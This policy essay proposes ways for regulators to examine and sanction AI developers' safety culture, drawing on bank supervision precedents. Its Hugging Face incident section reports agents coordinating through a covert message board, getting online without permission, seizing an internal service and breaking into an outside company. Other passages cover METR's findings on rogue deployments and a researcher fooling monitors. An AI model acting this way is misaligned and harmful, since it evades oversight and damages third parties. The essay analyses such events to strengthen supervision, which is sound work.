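Almost all of this evidence concerns habits, so a company could provide it without settling how dangerous its models are. But the company runs its own survey and can choose which of the examples to follow. A template that METR (2025) built from the Code has a separate heading for risk culture, so companies that use the template will at least have to write something there.

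Survey figures look more precise than they are. Suppose a developer has 40 safety staff, 30 of them answer a survey, and 24 say they feel comfortable raising concerns. The company would report 80 per cent. The true figure would be 60 per cent if the ten who did not answer were all uncomfortable, and 85 per cent if they were all comfortable. People who are afraid have the most reason not to answer, so the lower figure deserves more attention. If 21 of 30 respondents say they are comfortable a year later, the reported figure will have fallen by ten points, but the cause could be three people changing their minds or a different 30 people answering.

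Anonymity is also hard to protect in a team of six. Supervisors could publish results only for groups of ten or more, but this may hide the frightened team they most need to find. They could keep the results for smaller groups unpublished and use them to choose whom to interview.

Supervisors would probably learn more by asking staff about specific situations than about their feelings. A survey might include the question, "You notice that agents in separate tests are leaving notes for one another. Whom would you tell, and how soon?" If researchers would mention it at the next team meeting and security staff expect to hear within the hour, supervisors have found a gap before anything goes wrong.

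Loyalty, poor memory and coaching by lawyers commonly distort interviews. At an AI developer, many people also have strong motives to shade their answers. An employee with valuable shares might describe the culture as better than it is, and one who believes the company could kill everyone might describe it as worse, to slow the company down. The examiner should therefore ask about specific events, such as the last concern the employee raised, the date and who replied, and then check the answer against messages from that week. No finding should depend on one person's account unless a document or a second witness supports it.

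### Resignations

When safety staff resign in public, supervisors get testimony without having to ask for it, but its quality varies a lot. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make the company skip steps in its oversight.

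Coxon's statement is good evidence that some insiders sincerely fear the technology. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied publicly that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The episode is weak evidence about Anthropic's culture and, if anything, mildly favourable. A critic who had given up his shares reported no corner-cutting, and a senior manager felt able to agree with much of what he said. But four months is a short time, and Coxon may not have been there for the company's most difficult decisions.

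David Robinson's account would be more useful to an examiner. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He resigned in the autumn, and in October he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at the company (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). An examiner could check his complaint that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. The examiner would take the 12 reports, compare the dates when testing ended with the launch dates, and find out whether the people who wrote them had ever asked for more time and been refused.

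Another of Robinson's arguments needs different treatment because it is a judgement about whether OpenAI's strategy is adequate, and informed people disagree about it. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that the company's method of trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

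The number of public resignations is weak evidence about a company's safety culture. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes at least four senior people publicly leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February, but their reasons varied. Companies of this size lose people all the time, and those who publish essays are not typical of those who leave. The count may even mislead, since a company with frightened staff or strict exit agreements would probably have fewer public resignations than an open one.

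Agreement between separate witnesses is better evidence. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Robinson made a similar complaint more than two years later, after working on different things. The two may share an outlook, but a supervisor should treat the overlap as a reason to examine how OpenAI schedules its launches. If the company had to report every departure from its safety teams, as recommended earlier, examiners could also interview the people who left quietly.

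### The Hugging Face incident, decision by decision

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. OpenAI said its report concentrated on technical lessons and that it was still reviewing how its people had responded. The published record is therefore weakest on the questions a culture examiner would ask. The table shows what OpenAI has disclosed about its staff's decisions and what an examiner would want to know next.

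| Date | What OpenAI has disclosed | What an examiner would ask |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents getting online without permission | What did the team write down, whom did it tell, and did anyone reply? |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Who gave this advice, and had anyone on call ever stopped a test? |
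| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service; the leaders in charge did not know about the message board | Could the leaders see the record from 27 June? |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Who approved this, and did anyone argue for waiting? |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Who was watching the tests? |
| 19–21 July | A new alert exposed the agents' activity; OpenAI stopped the tests, linked them to Hugging Face and told the public | When did the chief executive and the board's safety committee find out? |

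Two groups of employees knew about the message board before the break-in, which came 46 days after the internal team's first observation, but they apparently did not tell OpenAI's leaders. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When WIRED asked why the employees had apparently not told him and other leaders, a spokesperson repeated that with hindsight the company could have responded earlier. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) took a similar view of the report. People could accept this criticism whether they think the agents were dangerous or clumsy.

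The cause is less clear. The team in May might have reported what it saw and received no answer. It might have thought the behaviour was an interesting quirk, assumed that the security staff already knew, or kept quiet to avoid delaying a training run. A better reporting channel would fix some of these problems but do little for people who were afraid of causing a delay. An examiner would read the team's messages from that week and then interview its members separately.

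The advice on 27 June is harder to judge. The on-call staff did consider the alert, but the test was designed to make agents hack, so an alarm about hacking may have looked like the test working normally. To avoid judging them by what happened later, an examiner should also read a sample of other alerts from the spring, including those that came to nothing. If the staff had stopped several other tests, the June decision was probably an honest mistake. If nobody had ever stopped one, the examiner should find out whether the staff believed they had the authority to, and how they expected a researcher to react the next morning.

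An examiner would also ask about monitoring. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If anyone had earlier suggested extending the monitors to these tests, the examiner would want to read the reply.

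OpenAI reacted much more strongly after the break-in. It paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and delayed its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This shows that the company will accept expensive delays after agents have harmed an outsider, but not that a warning from its own staff would be enough to make it do so.

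The timing of an inquiry affects how candid people are. Attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's has sent a subpoena, so employees now have legal reasons to choose their words carefully. A resident examiner who asked about the message board in June would probably have heard a fuller account.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After six months, an examiner should read the alert log and count the pauses. The examiner should then find the employees who stopped an expensive run over a false alarm and ask how their managers treated them. If one of them lost a good assignment afterwards, colleagues will have noticed, and the next person on call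 will probably spend the full 30 minutes looking for a reason to let the run continue.

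## Comparing developers when there are only a handful

Suppose an examiner reads six months of OpenAI's alert log and finds that staff paused four runs. The examiner would find it hard to judge whether four is a lot without knowing how staff at other developers respond to similar alerts. If the regulator read five developers' logs for the same months, it might find that staff at one company almost never pause a run. Bank supervisors make such comparisons in horizontal reviews, but they usually have more firms to compare.

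### What supervisors gain from comparing banks

Examiners can ask twenty banks how long they take to answer a loan officer's written objection. If most take about a week and one takes two months, the examiners learn the range of normal practice and which bank to visit next, without having decided beforehand how long is too long.

The comparison is also a check on capture. Supervisors who have spent three years at the slow bank may think two months is normal, but colleagues who have seen the other nineteen banks will not. It also puts pressure on the board, because directors will find it harder to dismiss an examiner's complaint as fussiness when every competitor answers within days.

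The Federal Reserve has become wary of these reviews. In April, two heads of its supervision division told staff to stop conducting them at the largest banks unless a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs (Guynn and Williams, 2026, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). Examiners must judge each bank against supervisory expectations, not its peers' best practice, though banks still receive the comparisons in confidence. Slides from Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026) list arguments for fewer or narrower reviews, including efficiency and less duplication. They also cite research suggesting that weak governance often shows up before financial stress, which is a reason to keep looking for it.

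### The Irish review of five banks

The closest precedent for comparing the cultures of a handful of AI developers is the Central Bank of Ireland's *Behaviour and Culture of the Irish Retail Banks* (2018). Irish banks had wrongly denied many customers cheap "tracker" mortgages, whose rates follow the European Central Bank's, and by mid-2018 had paid more than €557 million in redress and compensation. The finance minister asked the Central Bank to report on the retail banks' culture, and it examined the five main banks with help from the Dutch central bank.

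The reviewers focused on each bank's executive committee, the managers who run the bank day to day. They spent about 1,400 hours reading documents and chose roughly two recent decisions per bank in which the customer's interest competed with profit. They traced how the executives had reached each decision but did not judge whether it was right.

Next the reviewers sent the same survey to about 100 people at each bank, mostly the managers just below the executive committee. They held 75 interviews of about an hour and a half, 15 at each bank. Each interviewee had already answered a written questionnaire, which allowed more pointed questions. The reviewers also observed ten meetings, at least two per bank. Two or more examiners attended every interview and observation, and colleagues challenged their interpretations.

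The Central Bank found that several executive committees were still "firefighting" long after the financial crisis, which left little time for long-term change. Under pressure, some executives went back to giving orders. Senior managers passed even operational decisions up to the committee. Many banks were also too optimistic about their progress because they measured it against the crisis years.

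The law let the Central Bank publish little about any single bank, so its public report describes patterns across the group. Each bank received its own report, and the reviewers discussed the findings with its executives. The Central Bank then required each bank to submit an action plan, which supervisors would assess and follow up on. It didn't prescribe an ideal culture or give any bank a public score.

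Giving each bank a private report and publishing only pooled findings is a good model for an AI regulator. The workload is modest, since the interviews at each bank took only about 22 hours, and the private reports let supervisors be specific. But the public could not use the pooled findings to check later whether a particular bank had improved. The reviewers also learned little about life below senior management. The Financial Services Union (2018), which represents bank staff, wanted a more forthright report and complained that frontline staff had too little voice in it.

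A separate staff survey partly filled this gap. In the Irish Banking Culture Board's *IBCB Employee Survey 2018*, 91 per cent of staff said their colleagues acted honestly and ethically, but almost 15 per cent had seen unethical behaviour rewarded. The Board, an industry body, published combined results for the five banks and gave each bank its own results.

Even the Central Bank's careful report contains clues about individual banks. According to its section on diversity, one bank accounted for most of a cluster of applicants aged 65 to 69 for senior posts. People who knew the five boards could probably guess which bank.

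### What a published average gives away

Suppose a regulator scores five developers from 1 to 5 on how well they respond to internal warnings. The scores are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1, and the regulator publishes only the mean, 3.0.

A company that scored 4 can work out that all five scores add up to 15, so its four rivals share 11 points and average 2.75. Seven sets of rival scores fit that total. In three of them a rival scored 5, and in all but one at least one rival scored 4 or higher. The company therefore knows that it is above average, but not whether it is the best.

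If four of the companies share their scores, they can work out the fifth company's score. Their scores add up to 14, so the fifth must have scored 1. They don't need to conspire, because companies that do well may announce their scores.

| What the regulator publishes | What a company scoring 4 learns | What the four higher scorers learn together about the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 3.0 | Its rivals average 2.75 | It scored 1 |
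| Mean rounded to 3 | Its rivals average between 2.25 and 3.25 | It scored 3 or less |
| Median of 3 | At least three rivals scored 3 or less | It scored 3 or less |
| Lowest score 1, highest 4 | No rival scored 5, and at least one scored 1 | It scored 1 |

Rounding helps, but figures that are fairly harmless separately can reveal more in combination. If the regulator published both the exact mean and the range, the company scoring 4 could narrow the seven possible sets of scores to two, and in both, exactly one rival scored 1. Changes in membership also reveal scores. If a sixth developer joined, the mean rose to 3.17 and the others' scores had not changed, everyone could calculate that the newcomer scored 4. The annual aggregate report that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would have the same problem if it contained scores.

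A single bad company also distorts the average. If four developers score 4 and the fifth scores 1, the mean is 3.4, and four boards will hear that their company is comfortably above average. If there were twenty developers and only one scored 1 while the rest scored 4, the mean would be 3.85.

The regulator might also mistake chance for a pattern. Suppose the five companies are equally good and only examiners' errors decide the ranking, with no ties. Whichever company comes last in the first review has a one in five chance of coming last in the second. With twenty companies, the chance would be one in twenty. Coming last twice would therefore be weak grounds for punishing a developer. The chance of the same company coming last three times in a row would be one in 25. Officials might also credit their warning letter for an improvement that was due to luck, because the company that came last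 would move up at the next review four times out of five.

Words can identify a company as easily as numbers can. Rivals who read that "one developer shortened its tests because it had brought forward its next training run" would learn about a product plan and could probably work out whose it was. The Central Bank of Ireland printed anonymous remarks from its interviews, but an AI regulator would do better to paraphrase, because colleagues at an AI company might recognise a researcher from a favourite expression.

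Under competition law, developers that exchange launch dates, spending plans or salaries risk being accused of collusion. American antitrust agencies used to tell hospitals that they could safely take part in surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five hospitals, none contributing more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. A survey of five developers would only just have met the old minimum, and one of them would probably have accounted for more than a quarter of the total spending.

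A regulator that collects the information itself avoids most of this problem, because the companies don't exchange anything directly. But it must still be careful about what it tells them. If a developer that tests its models for six weeks learns that its rivals all test for three, its head of product will have a new argument for cutting the tests.

### When all five companies are wrong

Companies in a small industry can easily make the same mistake, because they hire from one another, read the same research and respond to the same competitors. A horizontal review would not reveal a mistake they all made, since no company would stand out.

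Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. There are reasonable arguments for this, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But examiners who compared only these four would have seen nothing unusual in any of them, because all four had loosened their commitments.

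The Federal Reserve's rule about judging banks against expectations therefore makes sense for AI too. The regulator should write down the minimum it expects before it sees the results, so that it can find even the best of the five developers inadequate.

### METR's comparison of four companies

METR's pilot this spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI resembles the Irish design, with a private report for each company and a joint public one. METR says it has also piloted risk assessments with Amazon, but the public report covers only the other four companies. That report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the project.

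METR measured the models' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also studied incidents that the companies privately reported to it. The main conclusions of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) apply to the four companies as a group. AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, less than two months after METR published, which suggests the warning was reasonable.

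Pooling the findings made the warning possible, since the companies might not have shown METR so much if it had planned to rank them. It also removed the information that would have helped people choose between them. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and outsiders can't tell which companies had the poor ones.

Anthropic let a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks and try to defeat its monitors while posing as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but METR thinks monitors able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once. Because Anthropic was the most open about its monitors, it is the developer outsiders can criticise by name. A regulator with the power to test all five developers in the same way would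 remove this penalty for openness.

Pooling companies' results does not hide a fact that is true of every company. METR reported that none of the four companies' most capable models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. This is useful to the public because it means people can still learn something by reading what the models write. But from the same report, each company also learned this fact about the design of its competitors' best models.

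### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, takes the opposite approach and names every company. Seven independent experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. They judged companies against fixed standards, not against each other, and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas. The experts relied mostly on public evidence, along with a survey that five companies answered.

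| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
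| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The Future of Life Institute's panel graded developers against fixed standards, so it could rank Anthropic first and still give it only a C+. The governance grade is the most relevant to culture because it covers whistleblowing policies and whether staff seem able to report concerns safely. The institute thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

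The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, so its reply may have decided their order. The order would also have reversed if one expert had raised one of Alibaba's grades by a full letter. The ranking can't support conclusions about differences this small.

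Changes over time need similar caution. xAI fell from fourth place in the winter 2025 edition to seventh in the next. For the first time, it had not answered the survey, and the Institute had added two indicators and a panel member. The fall may well reflect worse practice, but part of it could come from the missing survey response or the changes to the method.

The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say, or easily distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It also accepts that relying on documents may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

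OpenAI's result shows what public evidence can leave out. The Institute collected evidence until 3 June and put OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad tests and its work with outside testers. About a week before that date, an OpenAI team had seen agents getting online without permission, but no one on the panel could have known this.

### Designs for a group of five

An AI regulator could copy the Irish arrangement of private reports and a public summary, but the summary should describe practices and leave out scores. The regulator might write that "at some developers, on-call staff need a manager's approval to stop a training run, and several told us they would wait until morning to ask". Boards could act on this without knowing which developers it meant. In each company's private report, examiners would state whether it was one of them and describe a better arrangement they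 had seen elsewhere. They should first ask the company that uses that arrangement whether the description would reveal anything sensitive.

The examiners can still score the companies for their own use, to decide where to spend time. They should not base a finding on a company's rank, because a developer whose staff wait until morning has a problem even if staff at the other four do the same.

The regulator can also compare each developer with its own past. Suppose that last year half of a company's surveyed staff said they would report within an hour if an agent got online. If only a quarter say so now, something has probably changed, and examiners can investigate without mentioning any competitor. They need to keep the question the same and check who answered.

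The Irish banks' optimism is a warning about this method. A developer that measures its progress from its worst month will look good for years. If OpenAI measured from the Hugging Face incident, almost any later quarter would count as an improvement. An ordinary period before the incident is a better baseline, which is another reason to have examiners in place early.

The Federal Reserve's new rules on follow-up would be a bad model here. Guynn and Williams tell staff to close a finding as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, without testing whether the fix lasts, and to issue a new finding if it fails. That may be efficient for a missing document, but staff who have been afraid to speak for two years will not necessarily trust a new policy in its first month. An AI regulator should therefore return after six months and again after a year before it closes a finding about fear.

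The regulator could put some of the same questions to people outside AI to find assumptions that all the developers share. Engineers in nuclear power stations and airline maintenance crews also decide whether an odd reading justifies stopping expensive work. Examiners could ask them, "You see a warning that is probably false, and checking it will delay the job by a day. What do you do, and what will your manager say tomorrow?" If most nuclear engineers would stop and expect their manager's support, while most staff at all five developers would carry on, the regulator has found a weakness that comparing the five with each other could not reveal.

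Adding twenty power stations to the sample would cut the chance of one organisation coming last twice by luck alone to one in 25. But a power station changes slowly and has written procedures for most events, so its staff may find the question easier. The stations that volunteer will probably be those proudest of their record, which makes them a high standard to aim for but a poor guide to the average. The comparison should also cover only how people raise and answer concerns, because nuclear engineers can't tell a developer how many weeks to spend testing a model.

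## Sanctions that could take the place of capital requirements

Suppose examiners tell a developer that its on-call staff are afraid to stop an expensive training run. The company promises to improve but has changed nothing a year later. It has broken no rule, so a fine would be hard to justify. Its revenue is growing, so the board feels little urgency. An Australian bank in this position would probably have to hold more capital until its supervisor was satisfied.

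### How a capital add-on works

In 2017 APRA set up an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank after a series of incidents damaged the bank's reputation. The inquiry found that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution" and that an overly collegial atmosphere left too little room for criticism (APRA 2018). On the day it published the findings, APRA announced that it would add A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement, though it described the bank as financially sound.

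The bank had to keep A$1 billion more of its owners' money in the business instead of paying it out as dividends or using it to support new lending. *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on* equates this to adding A$12.5 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, because 8 per cent of A$12.5 billion is A$1 billion. If owners expect a return of 10 per cent a year and borrowing costs 5 per cent, replacing A$1 billion of borrowing with owners' money would cost the bank A$50 million a year until the supervisor is satisfied.

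Supervisors can adjust an add-on in small steps. ANZ, another large Australian bank, had an add-on of A$500 million from 2019, which APRA raised to A$750 million in 2024 and A$1 billion in April 2025. ANZ (2025) put the last increase at 0.05 of a percentage point of its core capital. Supervisors can also impose an add-on quickly and remove it gradually. Commonwealth Bank's took effect on the day the bank signed an agreement to reform. APRA (2020) announced it would halve the add-on because the bank had made progress, and APRA (2022) removed the rest.

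The supervisor doesn't have to prove that the bank broke a rule or lost money. When APRA (2025) raised ANZ's capital add-on, it cited a "reactive risk culture", although the bank had robust capital. John Lonsdale, its chair, said APRA was not prepared to wait for a serious problem before acting.

Capital add-ons do not always work. ANZ had carried one for more than five years when APRA found the weaknesses still present across the bank. Commonwealth Bank and Westpac, whose add-ons APRA eventually removed, had signed legally enforceable reform plans. Westpac signed in December 2020, and APRA removed the last A$500 million of the bank's add-on in October 2025 (APRA, 2025). ANZ did not sign such a plan until April 2025. Three banks are too few to prove much, but they suggest that extra capital works better when it comes with a plan the regulator can enforce.

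### Why extra capital would not protect the public from AI

A capital add-on also protects depositors and the insurance fund while the bank reforms. The main danger from an AI developer is harm to outsiders, not insolvency, so requiring it to hold more capital would do little to protect the public.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes "safety buffers" as an equivalent of capital requirements for models that developers use internally. One formula multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many users and systems it can affect. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, with factors of 0.5 and 0.25, would score 5 × 10²⁵. A company whose model scores high, or behaves erratically in tests, would have to spend more money and time on safety, undergo more independent audits and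 deploy the model more slowly.

Mehta also counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by the experts' independence and access. An hour with access to the model's internals counts in full, while an hour of ordinary queries counts for a fifth. A company could therefore improve its score by giving outsiders more access. Mehta describes these weights as placeholders.

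A supervisor could use such a buffer as a sanction by demanding, say, 25 per cent more testing from a company that ignored a finding about its culture. But Mehta measures autonomy and reach against the industry's leading models, so a developer's score would fall if a rival released a more autonomous model, even though the developer's own model was no safer. A company's penalty should not shrink because a competitor has become more dangerous.

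### Silicon Valley Bank and the cost of waiting

Supervisors do not always use the sanctions available to them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. One of its directors had told supervisors the year before that controls always lag behind growth.

Supervisors rated the bank's management as satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, although they repeatedly noted weak risk management. In November 2021 a new team made six findings about how the bank managed its liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals. The team hesitated to lower the rating because colleagues had judged the bank satisfactory only four months earlier. In 2022 officials began drafting an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to correct its management and risk controls. They worked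 on it for more than seven months, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

The Federal Reserve blamed the delay on a "consensus-driven environment" and a shift in policy that raised the burden of proof. Supervisors had to make a new decision before each further step, and they could always find a reason to wait for the next review. The bank faced almost no penalty for leaving findings open. Its executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and was not adjusted for risk.

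After the savings and loan crisis, Congress tried to keep supervisors from waiting to act by requiring them to take certain measures as a bank's capital fell through set categories, as Tarullo recounts. This rule could not help much at Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank's reported capital was comfortably above the minimum. An AI statute could instead require measures once a finding has gone uncorrected for set lengths of time. That time is easy to measure, and a company can't shorten it by changing its assumptions.

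### The Wells Fargo asset cap

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Other scandals followed, and in February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance and controls (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank could still take deposits and make loans. It also agreed to replace four directors within the year, and the Federal Reserve made every current director sign the order.

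Paul Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* sets out the terms of the action. The bank's total assets, averaged over two quarters, could not exceed their level at the end of 2017. Outside experts acceptable to the supervisor had to review the bank's improvements by 30 September 2018, and again once the changes had become part of ordinary work.

Wells Fargo expected the $1.95 trillion cap on its assets to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, according to Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). Its executives thought they could meet the conditions in about a year, but the cap lasted more than seven. Levitt, in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, puts the missed profits at roughly $36 billion, or about $5 billion a year. The estimate assumes that the bank would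 otherwise have grown as its main rivals did, which nobody can know, but even half that amount would make the cap one of the heaviest penalties a bank has faced.

Wells Fargo took the cap more seriously than it had taken fines. It hired thousands of people to oversee risk and spent years checking its procedures. Other banks noticed too. When Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer in 2024 to a question about whether the bank was under a secret asset cap, its shares fell 5 per cent before she could deny that it was.

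The bank and the regulator spent months arguing over what "adopt and implement" meant. During the pandemic the government asked banks to pass on emergency loans to small businesses, and Wells Fargo calculated that it could make only $10 billion of them before hitting the limit. The Federal Reserve agreed to an exception, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million by the time the first round of money ran out, and the delay hurt its customers.

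The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after outside reviewers and its own staff had assessed the improvements (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after finding that the bank had met every condition (Federal Reserve, 2026). American regulators were loosening supervision generally at the time, so the decision is weaker evidence of reform than it would have been a few years earlier.

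An earlier sanction worked much faster. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its plan for being wound up in a crisis, and the regulator barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up international units. The bank produced an acceptable plan within months, Levitt reports. Rewriting a plan is much easier than changing how more than 200,000 people work, but a bank can also respond faster when it knows exactly what will end the penalty.

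### Limits on growth and pace

The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a limit on the computing power it uses to train models. Supervisors could freeze this at the average of the last two quarters and exempt the computing that serves existing customers, so that hospitals and schools using the company's products would not suffer. They should also exempt computing for safety tests.

If a company had used 100 units of computing in each of the last two quarters and planned to use 150 in the next, it would have to drop or postpone a third of its plan. It might also have to pay for chips it could not use for training. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. A company could recover some of the money by serving more customers or reselling capacity,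 but its competitors would be training larger models.

A training limit would also slightly reduce the danger while it lasted, by slowing the company's development of more capable models. But training computation lacks the standard accounting definitions that bank assets have. A developer could relabel training runs as tests or find ways to get more from each operation. The supervisor would need to decide how to count computation before imposing the limit, and keep checking afterwards.

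A limit on headcount is easier to measure but less effective. Developers increasingly use AI to build AI, so a company that could not hire researchers could use more agents instead. It might also lay off safety staff to make room for engineers.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested measuring this by perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. For example, if a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half and the correct word after that one eighth, the square root of their product is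 one quarter. Its perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

OpenAI proposed this limit for the whole industry, but a supervisor could adapt it as a sanction. A developer that ignored findings would have to stay at its current limit while its rivals moved to the next. This would be attractive if perplexity tracked what makes a model dangerous. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan works for a competitor, but the objection is sound. A company could make a model far better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. The limit might even push a badly run company towards the kind of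 training that METR is checking for misaligned behaviour at OpenAI.

Computing power is therefore the better basis for a limit, although it is hard to count. A perplexity test could serve as a cross-check, provided the supervisor chose the text and kept it secret.

### Delaying a model

Tarullo observes that banks may address supervisors' concerns much more diligently when they want approval for a merger, because mergers are urgent. For an AI developer, the urgent event is usually a launch. Supervisors can set the length of a launch delay in days, and the delay affects the company immediately.

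A delay also gives a company time to fix defects in a model or its tests, but if supervisors find that junior staff are afraid to speak up, waiting thirty days won't make them less afraid. Supervisors should therefore attach a task to the delay, such as rerunning the tests that managers cut, and let the launch go ahead when the company finishes it.

A delayed release does not stop the company's own researchers from using the model, so a supervisor worried about AI agents inside the company would have to delay internal deployment too. Managers may mind this more, because it slows work on the next model.

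Delays can also discourage staff from speaking up, and an automatic halt during every technical dispute would do the same. The supervisor should penalise a company for failing to act on a finding, but never for the candid reporting that led to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation applies a similar rule to developers' reports on automated research, under which no company is penalised merely for a truthful disclosure.

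### Fines and corrective orders

New York can seek a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation of its new law. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a securities filing of 2 November, and at that rate it takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Using the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies, because the maximum fine lags behind their current revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned that much in every quarter of 2025, its turnover would have been $5.6 billion, and the largest possible fine in 2026 would be $168 million.

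The table compares these penalties with a 30-day delay of a model that would have raised Anthropic's revenue by a hypothetical 10 per cent.

| Sanction | Amount | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | Under 8 minutes |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| 3 per cent of turnover, at the 2025 rate | $168 million | 22 hours |
| 3 per cent of turnover, at the latest rate | $2.04 billion | 11 days |
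| 30-day delay | $554 million of revenue | 3 days |

The delay would cost less than the table suggests if customers bought the model a month later, and more if a rival launched first and kept those customers. If the statute allowed delays for uncorrected findings, a supervisor could still impose roughly three times the cost of the 2025-rate fine without showing that the company had broken a law.

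A company pays a fine once, whereas an add-on or a growth limit continues until the company changes. Fines are also slow to impose. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant was entitled to a jury trial when the SEC sought civil penalties for securities fraud. An American AI regulator might face the same argument and have to take some cases to court. Fines are still the right sanction for lying to examiners, destroying records or disobeying an order, because these are specific acts that a court can judge.

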